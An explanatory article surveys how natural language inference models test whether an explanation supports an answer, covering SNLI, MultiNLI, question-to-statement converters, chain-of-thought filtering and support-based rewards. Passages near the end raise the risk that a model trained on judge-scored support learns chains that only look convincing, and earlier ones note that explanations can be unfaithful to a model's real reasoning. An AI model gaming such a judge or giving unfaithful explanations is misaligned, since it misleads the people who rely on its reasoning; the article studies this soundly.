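# Natural language inference as a test of whether an explanation supports an answer

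## What natural language inference is and what it can ask of an explanation

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding what one text, the premise, implies about another, the hypothesis. The premise is assumed to be true, and the hypothesis gets one of three labels. *Entailment* means that the hypothesis follows from the premise, *contradiction* means that the premise rules it out, and *neutral* means that the premise leaves open whether it is true. Computer scientists have worked on the task since the early 2000s, often under the name "recognising textual entailment", because many programs depend on it. For instance, a question-answering system has to tell whether the passage it found contains the answer.

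More recently, researchers have used NLI to check the explanations that AI models give for their own answers. For example, a language model asked whether a dolphin is a fish or a mammal may answer "mammal" and explain that dolphins feed their young milk. An NLI model, meaning any model that assigns the three labels, can then check whether the explanation supports the answer, with the explanation as the premise and "A dolphin is a mammal" as the hypothesis.

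### Textual entailment is not logical entailment

In logic, a premise entails a conclusion if the premise cannot be true while the conclusion is false. NLI uses a looser definition of entailment. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini organised the first public competition on the task, and their account of it opens PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). They define a text as entailing a hypothesis if people would typically infer the hypothesis from the text, using common background knowledge. Under the definition that became standard, a text entails a hypothesis if a typical reader of the text would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true.

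"Most likely" means that a text can entail a hypothesis without making it certain. One text in the 2005 data mentions a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. He could have been badly wounded in the shootout and died in 1994, but the annotators still marked the pair as entailment because their rule was to accept very probable inferences.

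Background knowledge matters just as much. Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Textual Entailment*, give the example "There are Algerians in Paris", from which any reader will infer that there are Algerians in France. This does not follow by strict logic, since Paris could come to belong to another country. Some inferences are also logically valid even though no reader would make them. A contradiction implies everything, so the claim that Oswego both is and is not New York's capital logically implies that El Paso is the capital of Texas.

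Korman and colleagues think the standard definition is too broad. If John entered a million-ticket raffle, a reader may well infer that he most probably lost, but the text leaves open who won. They propose that a text entails a hypothesis only if a typical reader would be justified in inferring it outright. Many decent explanations also make an answer likely without settling it. An explanation *supports* an answer if, were it true, it would give good reason to accept the answer. Entailment is the strongest form of support.

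Their definition also depends on the reader. A chemist can infer a fact about FeSO₄·7H₂O from a sentence about ferrous sulfate heptahydrate, but most other people cannot. Judging whether an explanation leaves something out therefore requires specifying what its readers know.

The guidelines in NIST's *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011), written for a later round of the competition, limit the use of background knowledge. The text and that knowledge together must entail the hypothesis, but the knowledge alone must not, so the text has to contribute something.

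### How NLI models learn the labels

Researchers train an NLI model on many premise–hypothesis pairs that people have labelled. For each pair, the model produces three probabilities, one per label, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the human label more probable. On a new pair, the probability of entailment serves as an *entailment score*. Researchers can also skip this training and prompt a large language model for a label.

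The best-known training set is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) describe how they built it in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They showed about 2,500 online workers the captions of photographs without the photographs. Using the caption and what they knew about the world, the workers wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field," the instructions gave as examples that there are animals outdoors (definitely true), that some puppies are running to catch a stick (might be true) and that the pets are sitting on a couch (definitely false). Because the labels depend partly on world knowledge, models trained on SNLI learn textual entailment rather than logic.

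The result was 570,152 pairs. About a tenth of these pairs then received four more labels, each from a different person. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs, but all five agreed for only 58%, and agreement was lowest on the neutral label. So people can disagree about what follows from a photo caption, and explanations are often harder to understand than captions.

Captions also mostly describe concrete visual scenes, so questions of time, belief and possibility hardly come up. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, therefore collected 433,000 pairs from ten genres, including telephone conversations, government reports, travel guides and fiction. Their corpus, called MultiNLI or MNLI, proved harder than SNLI. A model design that reached 86.7% accuracy when trained and tested on SNLI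 reached about 72% when trained and tested on MNLI. Both corpora are still in use, and *Lost in Inference* (2024) uses them to evaluate large language models.

Neither corpus consists of explanations and answers, and the mismatch is not trivial. "Animals that feed their young milk are mammals" is a general rule, which is not the sort of thing one writes under a photograph. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) points to a further gap by dividing entailments into explicit ones, which follow from the wording, and implied ones, which take an extra step of reasoning or world knowledge. Most existing NLI benchmarks hold a disproportionate share of the explicit kind. Getting from milk to mammals is the implied kind. (The corpora also contain accidental word patterns that a model can learn in place of the task.)

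### Why researchers wanted an automatic test

The older way to score an explanation automatically is to compare it with a reference explanation that a person wrote. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts the short word sequences that the two have in common. But several good explanations for the same answer can share hardly any words. Kayser and colleagues (2021), in *e-ViL*, a benchmark for explanations of answers about images, give the question "Is the girl happy?" One correct explanation for "Yes" might be that she has a big smile, and another that her team has just scored a goal. An overlap measure would give one a low score when compared with the other. The opposite failure is at least as bad, since one wrong word can ruin an explanation and barely lower its score.

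In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) had people write explanations for the labels in SNLI and trained a model to produce a label and an explanation together. The model's explanations scored 22.40 on BLEU against the human ones, almost the same as the 22.51 that human explanations scored against each other. The researchers then read the model's explanations for the first 100 test examples. The model had the label right in 80 of them, but only 34.68% of the explanations for those 80 were correct. They concluded that BLEU was unreliable for judging explanations, and Camburu's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), still listed automatic evaluation as an open question. Kayser and colleagues later compared ten automatic measures with human ratings of 3,566 explanations. The best measure had a correlation of 0.293 with the ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

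Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) asked people directly whether an explanation supported an answer. In *WT5?!*, they trained Google's T5 language model to write an explanation after each prediction. They reported overlap scores but said these "only loosely measure" quality. For each dataset, they showed five raters the input, predicted label and explanation for 100 examples. The raters judged whether each explanation supported the label, and the majority judgment was used.

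| Dataset | Overlap with reference | Model explanations raters accepted | Human-written explanations raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (inference) | 33.7 (BLEU) | 90% | 78% |
| CoS-E (common-sense questions) | 5.17 (BLEU) | 30% | 16% |
| Movie Reviews (sentiment) | 31.5 (token F1) | 94% | 99% |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 76.9 (token F1) | 50% | 51% |

In the last two rows, the explanations are passages picked from the input, and token F1 measures how far the model picked the same words as the human annotators. The overlap was far higher on MultiRC, yet raters accepted only half of the explanations there and nearly all of those for film reviews. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but no one could have predicted the raters' verdicts from the overlap scores. References can also be unreliable. Raters rejected 84% of the explanations that came with the CoS-E dataset,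 some of which were gibberish.

Human raters are slow and cost money. Kayser and colleagues employed more than 200 of them but found it "prohibitively expensive" to use human ratings for tuning their models, so they used a blend of overlap measures that their own study later found weak. An NLI model is an obvious candidate to replace the raters. It needs no reference explanation, runs in a fraction of a second, and predicts whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, which is close to what the raters in the WT5 study had to decide.

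Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* that evaluating explanations must always involve human judgment. They studied a public leaderboard for question-answering systems that cite their evidence, and found that the correlation between its official score and human ratings fell over time, from moderately positive to low and in places negative. They suspect Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good one once people start to aim for it. An entailment score could have the same problem if people used it as a target.

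### Support, truth and faithfulness

"Is this a good explanation?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

*Does the explanation support the answer?* It does if the explanation would be a good reason to accept the answer, supposing the explanation were true.

*Is the explanation true?* This depends on the world. Raters in the e-ViL study marked insufficient justification and untrue descriptions of the image as separate shortcomings. "Because it's cloudy" may be true of a picture but not be enough to show that the sea is not calm. "There is a person riding a surfboard on a wave" supports the answer "surfing", but it is false if the surfer in the picture is a dog. Depending on the model, raters found insufficient justification in 23% to 26% of explanations and an untrue description of the image in 16% to 25%.

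*Is the explanation faithful?* An explanation is faithful if it reflects what caused the model to give its answer. Schuff and colleagues imagine a system whose explanation is both convincing and an accurate account of how the system decided. If that system is replaced by one that reaches the same answer in a different way, and the explanation is left unchanged, the explanation is just as convincing but no longer faithful. Narang and colleagues acknowledge that their raters' approval doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, since a model could make up a reasonable-sounding explanation that has nothing to do with how it reached its prediction.

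NLI between explanation and answer addresses only the first of these questions. The NLI model receives two pieces of text, with no new evidence about the world and no information about the computation that produced the answer. A false premise should not count against the inference. Korman and colleagues point out that one can properly infer "The moon is made of cheese" from "The moon is made of green cheese" without believing either.

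Evaluation schemes have not always separated these questions. For simplicity, the e-ViL benchmark gives any explanation of a wrong answer a score of zero, however well it supports that answer. The rating form in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses its lowest mark for two different faults: contradicting the predicted label and contradicting the input text. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) compares separate scores for whether an explanation justifies the answer, adds anything beyond restating the question and answer, and agrees with common sense, but none of these scores measures faithfulness.

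### Five explanations about a dolphin

The simple question "Is a dolphin a fish or a mammal?" shows how support, entailment and truth differ. Here are five explanations a model might give, each with the verdict an ideal test of support would return.

| | Explanation | Answer | Ideal verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) complete | "Animals that feed their young milk are mammals. Dolphins feed their young milk." | mammal | supports |
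| (b) general rule missing | "Dolphins feed their young milk." | mammal | supports, for readers who know the rule |
| (c) circular | "A dolphin is clearly a mammal, as any biologist will confirm." | mammal | does not support |
| (d) valid but false | "Every sea animal with fins is a fish. Dolphins are sea animals with fins." | fish | supports |
| (e) irrelevant | "Dolphins often swim alongside ships." | mammal | does not support |

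Explanation (a) should pass under any sensible standard, though strict logic would also require the premise that dolphins are animals. Nobody would think of stating that premise, and ordinary explanations leave many others like it to the reader.

The label for (b) depends on which standard is used. Under strict logic the label is neutral, because nothing in the sentence connects milk with mammals. Textual entailment allows the reader to supply that connection, and most adults can. A child who has not learned it may find (b) interesting as a fact about dolphins, but would have no reason to draw the conclusion from it.

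The correct NLI label for explanation (c) is entailment, because if a dolphin is clearly a mammal, it is a mammal. But a statement is not a reason to believe itself. Expert testimony can be a reason to believe something, but here the biologists only agree with the answer and add no fact about dolphins. Explanation (c) should therefore fail an ideal test of support, which means the test cannot simply report the entailment label. The WT5 researchers seem to have anticipated this problem. Their rating form for inference tasks included a second question about whether the explanation merely restated the sentence.

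Explanation (d) should pass. Its first sentence and its answer are false, but if both of its sentences were true, a dolphin would be a fish. The reader doesn't have to supply an unstated premise. Of the five explanations, only (c), which is circular, and (d), which is false, strictly entail their answers as written.

The right label for (e) is neutral, but a careless judge could miss this because the hypothesis is true and most people know it before they read anything about ships. The rule against relying on knowledge alone exists for this case. The judge must set aside background knowledge about the answer, but still use background knowledge about milk for (b).

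## Testing whether a whole explanation entails the answer

The simplest version of the test treats the whole explanation as one block of text. It has four steps.

### From explanation to score

The hypothesis has to be a statement, so the first step is to combine the question "Is a dolphin a fish or a mammal?" with the answer "mammal" to get "A dolphin is a mammal." The second step is to use the explanation as the premise. For the complete explanation (a), the premise is "Animals that feed their young milk are mammals. Dolphins feed their young milk."

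In the third step the NLI model reads the pair and produces a raw number, or logit, for each label. Suppose the logits are 3.2 for entailment, 0.9 for neutral and −1.5 for contradiction. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing by the total:

P(entailment) = e^3.2 / (e^3.2 + e^0.9 + e^−1.5) = 24.53 / 27.22 ≈ 0.90

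The same sum gives about 0.09 for neutral and 0.01 for contradiction, so the entailment score is 0.90. This is the probability of the entailment label, not the probability that the answer is true given the explanation. An explanation that made the answer 60% likely could correctly score near zero, because the right label would be neutral.

The last step is to use the score to decide whether the explanation supports the answer. One option is to accept the explanation if its score is above a threshold, say 0.5. A higher threshold accepts fewer bad explanations but also rejects more good ones. The other option is to rank several candidates and keep the best. Ranking works even if the scores are all too high or all too low, but it always picks a candidate, even if none is supported. If "Dolphins often swim alongside ships" scores 0.06 for "mammal" and 0.03 for "fish" (invented numbers again),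 ranking picks "mammal" even though the explanation doesn't support it.

### Turning a question and an answer into a statement

The statement for the dolphin question is easy to write by hand, but researchers with thousands of questions need a program, and the conversion is harder than it looks. Demszky, Guu and Liang (2018), in *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets*, first wrote grammatical rules, which turned "When was Madonna born?" and "August 16, 1958" into "Madonna was born in August 16, 1958." They then trained a neural network on about 100,000 questions and answers with matching statements, mostly written or corrected by online workers. The network learned to write "on August 16", but when given a question about when Johnson crashed into a wall, it wrote that Johnson "shot into the wall".

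The network's statement was identical to a human-written one in 44% to 57% of cases, depending on the dataset. These figures understate the quality of its statements, since most have more than one correct wording. But an error like "shot" changes the hypothesis, so a good explanation of the crash would fail the test.

Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021), in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, trained a larger converter on the same data and studied what went wrong. Their premises were sentences from documents rather than explanations written by a model, but the procedure is otherwise the same. They examined 300 cases in which their NLI model's verdict disagreed with the answer key, and traced only seven to the converter. (This is a share of the errors, so it doesn't give the rate at which conversion fails.)

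The converter failed in two ways. Sometimes it turned an answer of the wrong type into a sensible statement. For example, the question-answering system answered "Mike Pence" when asked how old the US vice president was, and the converter produced "Mike Pence is the vice president of the United States." That was true at the time, and many texts would entail it, so a nonsensical answer could pass. In other cases the question was long and the converter copied it without including the answer. One question described how Theodore Roosevelt formed the Progressive Party and asked for the party's other name, but the converter produced only a statement that Roosevelt had formed the party. Five of the seven conversion errors led the NLI model to accept a wrong answer.

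Omitted answers were a bigger problem for Fortier-Dubois and Rosati (2022), in *Using contradictions improves question answering systems*. Their converters of every size often left out the answer when the question was long or had complex syntax. Forcing the converters to include it often produced ungrammatical or meaningless sentences. They settled on a crude fix, adding the answer to the end of any statement that contained fewer than half of the answer's words. This could make the hypothesis repetitive, but without the answer it would not contain the claim being tested.

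### What else goes into the premise

An explanation usually follows a question, and often a passage that the question is about. Adding either one to the premise can change the label. The labels below are the ones a careful reader would give.

| Premise | Label for "A dolphin is a mammal" |
|---|---|
| "Every fish has gills, and dolphins have none." | neutral |
| The same, plus "A dolphin is either a fish or a mammal." | entailment |
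| "Dolphins often swim alongside ships." | neutral |
| The same, plus "Dolphins are mammals that live in water." | entailment |

In the second row, the added sentence states what the question assumes. The explanation works by elimination, which requires the list of options. Including the question seems fair here, since anyone reading the explanation has just read the question.

The last row is more worrying. The added sentence, which could come from an encyclopedia article supplied with the question, entails the answer by itself. The remark about ships contributes nothing but still passes. With the source text in the premise, the test shows whether the source and the explanation together support the answer, not whether the explanation does so alone. A simple precaution is to score the source text alone first. If it already entails the answer, a high score for the combination is not evidence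 that the explanation supports the answer.

Leaving the source out also causes problems, because sentences often depend on what came before them. "It feeds its young milk" supports nothing until the reader knows what "it" is. Chen and colleagues trained a second program to rewrite a sentence so that it makes sense alone, for instance by replacing "The series" with "The series The Good Place". They then compared the original sentence, the rewritten sentence and the full passage as premises. Rewriting helped on average across their five question-answering datasets. But the full passage did better than the rewritten sentence on two of them, one of real search queries and one of biomedical questions, evidently because some of the necessary information was elsewhere in the passage.

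The rewriting program accounted for 11 of the 300 errors. In one, the premise credited "The work" to Sun Tzu without naming *The Art of War*, so the NLI model rejected the correct answer to the question of who wrote that book.

### Correct answers without support

An NLI model trained only on MultiNLI did fairly well when Chen and colleagues tested it on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset in which some questions have no answer in the passage. It accepted 82.5% of the correct answers to answerable questions and rejected 78.5% of the answers that a question-answering system proposed for unanswerable ones. But across all five datasets, models trained only on standard NLI data were poor at picking out the system's correct answers.

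The researchers therefore made new training pairs from a question-answering dataset, labelling a pair as entailed if a question-answering system's answer was correct. The best results came from combining the retrained NLI model's score with the question-answering system's own confidence. When the combination answered only the 20% of questions it was most confident about, its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answers, was 87.1, compared with 81.6 for the question-answering system alone.

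The labelling rule treats a correct answer as one the text supports, but an answer can be correct without that support. For example, Ted Danson is the correct answer to a question about who plays the bad guy in the television series *The Good Place*. The premise sentence says that Danson plays a character called Michael, who designed a heaven-like utopia, but it doesn't say that Michael is the bad guy. The NLI model rejected the answer.

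In 67 of the 300 supposed errors, the answer was right but the text did not justify it. Chen and colleagues think the model should reject such answers, and they are surely correct if the purpose is to test support. A benchmark that takes its labels from an answer key will count these rejections as mistakes and so underrate a good test of support.

Demszky and colleagues pointed out a further difficulty, which is that a wrong answer need not contradict the text. The sentence about ships leaves both "A dolphin is a fish" and "A dolphin is a mammal" open. An answer key can therefore separate entailed pairs from the rest, but it cannot show which of the rest are neutral and which are contradictions.

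### Using contradiction to choose between answers

The contradiction score might still be useful for ranking. Fortier-Dubois and Rosati had NLI models choose between the options in nine multiple-choice datasets, with the accompanying passage as the premise. With their strongest model, picking the option with the highest entailment score gave an average accuracy of 74.5%, picking the one with the lowest contradiction score gave 76.6%, and combining the two scores gave 76.8%.

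Contradiction's small overall lead comes entirely from Cosmos QA, a dataset of questions about everyday stories whose answers often depend on common sense. Accuracy there was 36.2% with entailment and 59.3% with contradiction. On the other eight datasets, entailment was slightly ahead, averaging 79.3% to contradiction's 78.7%. The two weaker NLI models tested also did better with entailment overall. A question-answering model's own confidence gave higher accuracy than all of these methods, at 84.1%, and adding both NLI scores to it raised accuracy only to 84.6%.

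The Cosmos QA result makes sense because a story that never states the answer won't give any option a high entailment score, but it may still rule out the wrong options. A high contradiction score is a good reason to reject an explanation, but a low score is no reason to accept one, since irrelevant remarks usually score low too.

### How well do models and people judge support?

Explanations from language models usually have several sentences, while the premises in SNLI and MultiNLI are mostly single sentences. In *Are Machines Better at Complex Reasoning?*, Sanyal, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built a harder benchmark from ten existing datasets. Three are NLI datasets (WaNLI, FEVER and ANLI). Five are sets of questions about a passage or situation (Cosmos QA, SocialIQA, DREAM, BoolQ and RACE), which the researchers turned into statements with Chen and colleagues' converter. Only the last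 two, Entailer and ECQA, have explanations as premises. The benchmark has two labels, "support" and "not support", and the second covers both neutral and contradiction.

For language models that follow instructions, the researchers supplied the premise and hypothesis and asked whether, given the premise, the hypothesis was correct. They then compared the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" as its next word:

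s = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60 and "No" 0.20, the score is 0.75, because the remaining 0.20 on other words is ignored. A score above 0.5 counts as "support". The probabilities for OpenAI's GPT-4 weren't available, so the researchers used the word it produced.

They drew 100 pairs from each dataset and had both models and people judge all 1,000. Three online workers, chosen through two qualifying tests, judged each pair, and the majority decided. The measure was macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the two classes. F1 combines the share of a class's true members that a judge finds with the share of the judge's picks that are right. The last column below was calculated from the ECQA scores and is not in the study.

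| Judge | Average, ten datasets | Entailer | ECQA | Share of ECQA pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on NLI data | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.37 | about 59% |
| Entailer-11B, trained on Entailer | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.49 | about 96% |
| Flan-T5-xxl | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.49 | about 96% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.48 | about 92% |
| GPT-4 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.48 | about 92% |
| People | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.48 | about 92% |

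People and GPT-4 both scored only 0.48 on ECQA because every pair in the dataset has the same correct label. ECQA consists of explanations that people wrote for correct answers, so that label is always "support". Once a judge rejects a single pair, its F1 for "not support" is zero, because no pair belongs to that class. The average F1 of the two classes then stays below 0.5, however good the judge is. On a balanced dataset, 0.48 would be about chance. On ECQA, it means an F1 of 0.96 for "support", which a judge gets by accepting about 92% of the pairs.

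Most of the judges did well on ECQA, meaning that they accepted good explanations, but the dataset cannot show whether they would reject bad ones. A program that always answered "support" would get a perfect score, as Sanyal and colleagues note in an appendix. ECQA also lowers the averages, which rise without it to 0.66 for RoBERTa, 0.78 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for people.

Entailer, which consists mainly of short science explanations, is the only dataset of the ten that pairs explanations with both labels. People scored 0.91 on it and GPT-4 scored 0.80. The much smaller RoBERTa also beat GPT-4. These results come from a sample of 100 pairs, which is too small to support strong conclusions. GPT-4's score rose from 0.80 on the sample to 0.86 on the full Entailer set, and from 0.68 to 0.85 on RACE. The 0.02 difference between the averages for people and GPT-4 is therefore too small to show that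 either is better.

The researchers also sorted 400 of the pairs by the kind of reasoning they required. People were slightly better when the answer took one easy step, and GPT-4 was clearly better when it took several. In one of the easy pairs, the premise is that iron oxide can be made from oxygen and rust, both of which are gases at room temperature, and the hypothesis is that it can be made from two elements that are gases at room temperature. People chose the dataset's label, "support", and GPT-4 did not.

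Rust is neither a gas nor an element. It is impossible to know why GPT-4 answered no, but the workers and the models had different instructions. The workers were told to assume that the premise and the claim were correct, even if they disagreed. The prompt for the models didn't say this, and asked whether the hypothesis was "correct", which a model could reasonably take as a question about the facts. The researchers tried six wordings on Flan-T5-xxl, including one that asked whether the premise supports the hypothesis, and its average stayed between 0.69 and 0.72, but none of the six told the model to take a false premise as true.

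### Training a verifier to rank

Sanyal and colleagues then trained Flan-T5-xxl, an open model from Google, to do the job better. They tried two methods. In the first, classification, the model learns to output "Yes" for supported hypotheses and "No" for the others. In the second, ranking, the model gets one premise *p* with two hypotheses, a better-supported *h* and a weaker *h′*, and learns to give *h* the higher score. The weaker hypotheses were wrong options from multiple-choice questions and statements that GPT-3.5 wrote to contradict the premise.

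The paper prints the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as

max{0, s(p, h) − s(p, h′) + m}

where *m* is a margin, such as 0.3. This appears to be the wrong way round. Suppose the model correctly scores *h* at 0.9 and *h′* at 0.2. The printed loss is 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.0, a heavy penalty for being right. If the model gets them backwards, the loss is zero. The usual form of this loss swaps the two scores:

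max{0, s(p, h′) − s(p, h) + m}

Now the correct order gives a loss of 0 and the reverse order gives a loss of 1.0. A model trained on the printed formula would learn to rank the worse hypothesis higher. The trained model did well, so the error is presumably in the printed formula rather than in the experiment.

On the full benchmark, Flan-T5-xxl averaged 0.71 before training, 0.77 after classification training and 0.78 after ranking training, compared with 0.79 for GPT-4. Most of ranking's advantage over classification came from Cosmos QA, where the score rose from 0.66 to 0.83. Wrong options in such datasets are often just less good than the right one. In one SocialIQA question, Alex tells campers a very scary ghost story, and the correct answer is that Skylar will want to run away screaming. Wanting to cry is marked wrong, though it is also plausible. Classification teaches the model that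 the story doesn't support crying at all, while ranking only teaches it that crying is the weaker option.

The choice between classification and ranking made almost no difference for explanations. On Entailer, classification scored 0.85 and ranking scored 0.86. Classification scored slightly higher on all three NLI datasets.

### Filtering chains of thought

A verifier of this kind is useful when a model answers by majority vote. Models often do better on hard questions if they write a chain of thought first, and better still if they write many chains and take the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. Some chains do not support their final answers, but an ordinary vote counts them as much as the rest.

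Sanyal and colleagues sampled 40 chains for each question. They combined the question and each chain's answer into a statement and scored each chain against its own statement. They then kept the five highest-scoring chains and took the vote among their answers. The questions came from CommonsenseQA and from the easy and challenge sets of ARC, a collection of school science questions. The table gives the average accuracy.

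| Model writing the chains | Vote among all 40 | Vote among the best five | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 | 58.6% | 67.0% | 8.5 |
| Codex-001 | 59.6% | 68.7% | 9.1 |
| LaMDA-137B | 67.2% | 74.1% | 6.9 |
| ChatGPT | 87.3% | 89.0% | 1.7 |

The average gain is a little over 6 points. ChatGPT, here a 2023 version and the strongest of the four models, gained the least, partly because it had less room to improve. The filter also removed a smaller share of its errors, about 14% compared with 20% to 23% for the others. The benefit probably shrinks as models get better at writing chains that match their answers, and all four models are now old. Keeping five chains worked better than keeping 3, 10, 20 or 30. When very few chains are kept, one bad chain can swing the vote, and when many are kept, the filter removes few of them.

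The filter improves accuracy because a mismatch between a chain and its answer is often a sign of an error, but it doesn't check whether the chain is true. One ARC question asks which system of the body breaks down food to provide energy for cells. One chain included the statement that the digestive system breaks down food but ended with the answer "excretory", so the filter rejected it. Another included the false claim that the circulatory system breaks food down into nutrients and ended with the answer "circulatory". The filter kept that chain because the claim supports the answer, even though both are wrong.

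### Rewarding support during training

A filter leaves the model that writes the explanations unchanged. Researchers have also used support scores to train that model to produce better explanations.

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Plausible Extractive Rationalization through Semi-Supervised Entailment Signal*, used an NLI model to help train a system whose explanations are sentences picked from a document. One part of the system, the explainer, selects the sentences, and another part predicts the answer from those sentences alone. Training the explainer normally requires people to mark the right sentences in thousands of documents. Yeo and colleagues used such marks for only 10% of the training data to fine-tune the NLI model, which then marked sentences for the explainer. The NLI model picked sentences that entailed the claim if the correct verdict was "supported", and sentences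 that contradicted it if the verdict was "refuted". For the claim that *Kung Fu Panda* made more than $1 million on its opening day, it should pick the sentence giving the day's takings as $20.3 million.

A score from 0 to 100 measured how well the selected sentences matched the ones people had marked. On FEVER, where the task is to check claims against Wikipedia, the system scored 80.1, compared with 83.4 for a system trained on all the human marks and 38.9 for an earlier method that used none. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it scored only 29.6, compared with 76 for a system trained on all the human marks. People had often marked long runs of consecutive sentences in BoolQ, and many of these sentences had no clear connection to the question when read individually.

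Yeo and colleagues also inserted a decoy sentence that resembled the claim but was about someone else. On FEVER, their explainer selected the decoy 32.3% of the time, compared with 54.6% for the system trained on all the human marks. Without the fine-tuning, the NLI model tended to label neutral sentences as entailed, for instance because they shared a name with the claim, and the match with human choices fell by more than half on two of the datasets.

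Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoRA*, applied a similar idea to chains of thought. Their support score comes from an LLM judge rather than an NLI model. The judge is a large language model that grades the chain against a written list of criteria. It sees the question, the chain and the model's answer, but not the correct answer. Six criteria are general, such as whether the chain uses relevant evidence and whether it connects to the chosen option. Two more depend on the subject, including whether the medical or scientific facts are right. Unlike an entailment score, the support score therefore mixes support with truth.

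The training method is reinforcement learning. The model writes eight responses to each question, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. The reward for a response is

R = A(1 + λT) − γ(1 − A)C − β·max(C − Q, 0)

*A* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. *C* is the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen option, and *Q* is the judge's support score. *T* is a combined score that rises when both *C* and *Q* are high and falls when they differ. The Greek letters are fixed weights. A correct answer earns a reward, with a bonus if the chain supports it. The penalty for a wrong answer grows with the model's confidence. There is also a penalty when confidence exceeds support, whether or not the answer is right.

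The formula lets the model reduce its losses on a wrong answer by arguing better for it. If *A* is 0 and *C* is 0.9, for example, raising *Q* from 0.3 to 0.9 removes the last penalty. The model can also reduce its losses by being less confident, which is the desired behavior.

Xiong and colleagues trained three small open models on 200 questions from each of three datasets and tested them on 500 more. The datasets were MathQA (mathematics), MedQA (medical exams) and OpenBookQA (elementary science). Support scores from a judge not used in training rose in all nine combinations of model and dataset. CoRA was more accurate than a reward for correct answers alone in five combinations and less accurate in four. Support rose most for Google's Gemma 2 9B on MedQA.

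| Gemma 2 9B on MedQA | Accuracy | Support score | Gap between confidence and support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.8% | 81.5 | 18.3 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 54.6% | 82.6 | 16.9 |
| CoRA | 55.6% | 94.5 | 6.0 |

Training shrank the gap between confidence and support by two-thirds, as intended. Gemma's accuracy and calibration figures imply that its average confidence was close to 98% before and after training, so nearly all of the change came from higher support scores rather than lower confidence. The trained model still got 44% of the questions wrong, but the judge rated its explanations 94.5 out of 100 on average, so a doctor reading them would have little warning of which answers to distrust.

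Some of the improvement in support may be real, and the scores also rose under two other judges. But all three judges were language models using the same rubric, and Xiong and colleagues did not compare the judges' scores with human ratings, a limitation they acknowledge. Goodhart's law would apply here because a model rewarded for support can learn to write chains that justify its answers better or chains that only look that way to a judge, and the judge's scores cannot be used to tell which it has learned.

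## Testing the sentences and steps of an explanation

A low score for a whole explanation means that something is wrong with it, but doesn't show where. Someone checking a ten-step argument for a medical treatment needs to know which step to look at. Several research groups have therefore applied NLI to single sentences and steps. Unlike testing the whole explanation, this requires deciding what to compare each sentence with and how to combine the results into one verdict.

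### Requiring every sentence to entail the claim

Kotonya and Toni (2020), in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*, defined three properties that a program can check sentence by sentence. They collected 11,832 health claims from fact-checking and news websites, each with a verdict (true, false, mixture or unproven) and a journalist's short explanation. For an explanation with sentences e₁ to e_N and a claim C, the properties are:

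- *Strong global coherence*: every sentence entails the claim (eᵢ ⊨ C for every i).
- *Weak global coherence*: no sentence contradicts the claim (eᵢ ⊭ ¬C for every i).
- *Local coherence*: no two sentences contradict each other (eᵢ ⊭ ¬eⱼ for every i and j).

The symbol ⊨ means "entails", ⊭ means "does not entail" and ¬ means "not".

Five people rated the journalists' explanations for 25 claims, and three NLI models checked the full test set of 1,183. The table gives the share of explanations found to have each property.

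| Judge | Strong global | Weak global | Local |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 98.4% | 65.6% |
| Decomposable attention model, trained on SNLI | 8.7% | 87.6% | 55.2% |
| RoBERTa, trained on SNLI | 1.3% | 75.9% | 52.1% |
| RoBERTa, trained on MultiNLI | 2.7% | 87.5% | 54.8% |

People judged about three-quarters of the explanations strongly coherent, but the NLI models classified very few that way. The complete dolphin explanation (a) shows one reason. Its first sentence, "Animals that feed their young milk are mammals," doesn't mention dolphins, so it doesn't entail on its own that a dolphin is a mammal. The explanation therefore lacks strong coherence, even though its two sentences together entail the answer. Most arguments similarly combine a general rule with a particular fact to reach a conclusion that neither would justify alone. Each extra premise must also entail the claim by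 itself, so a thorough explanation is less likely to pass than a brief one. The circular explanation (c) passes because its only sentence states the answer.

The definition also fails for false claims, because a good explanation of why a claim is false should contradict it. Kotonya and Toni allowed for this by counting such contradictions as neutral, so the explanation can still have weak coherence. But it can't have strong coherence, because a neutral sentence doesn't entail the claim. Only about half of the claims in the dataset are true. A fairer test would include the verdict in the hypothesis, for example "It is false that watching *Peppa Pig* makes autism more likely."

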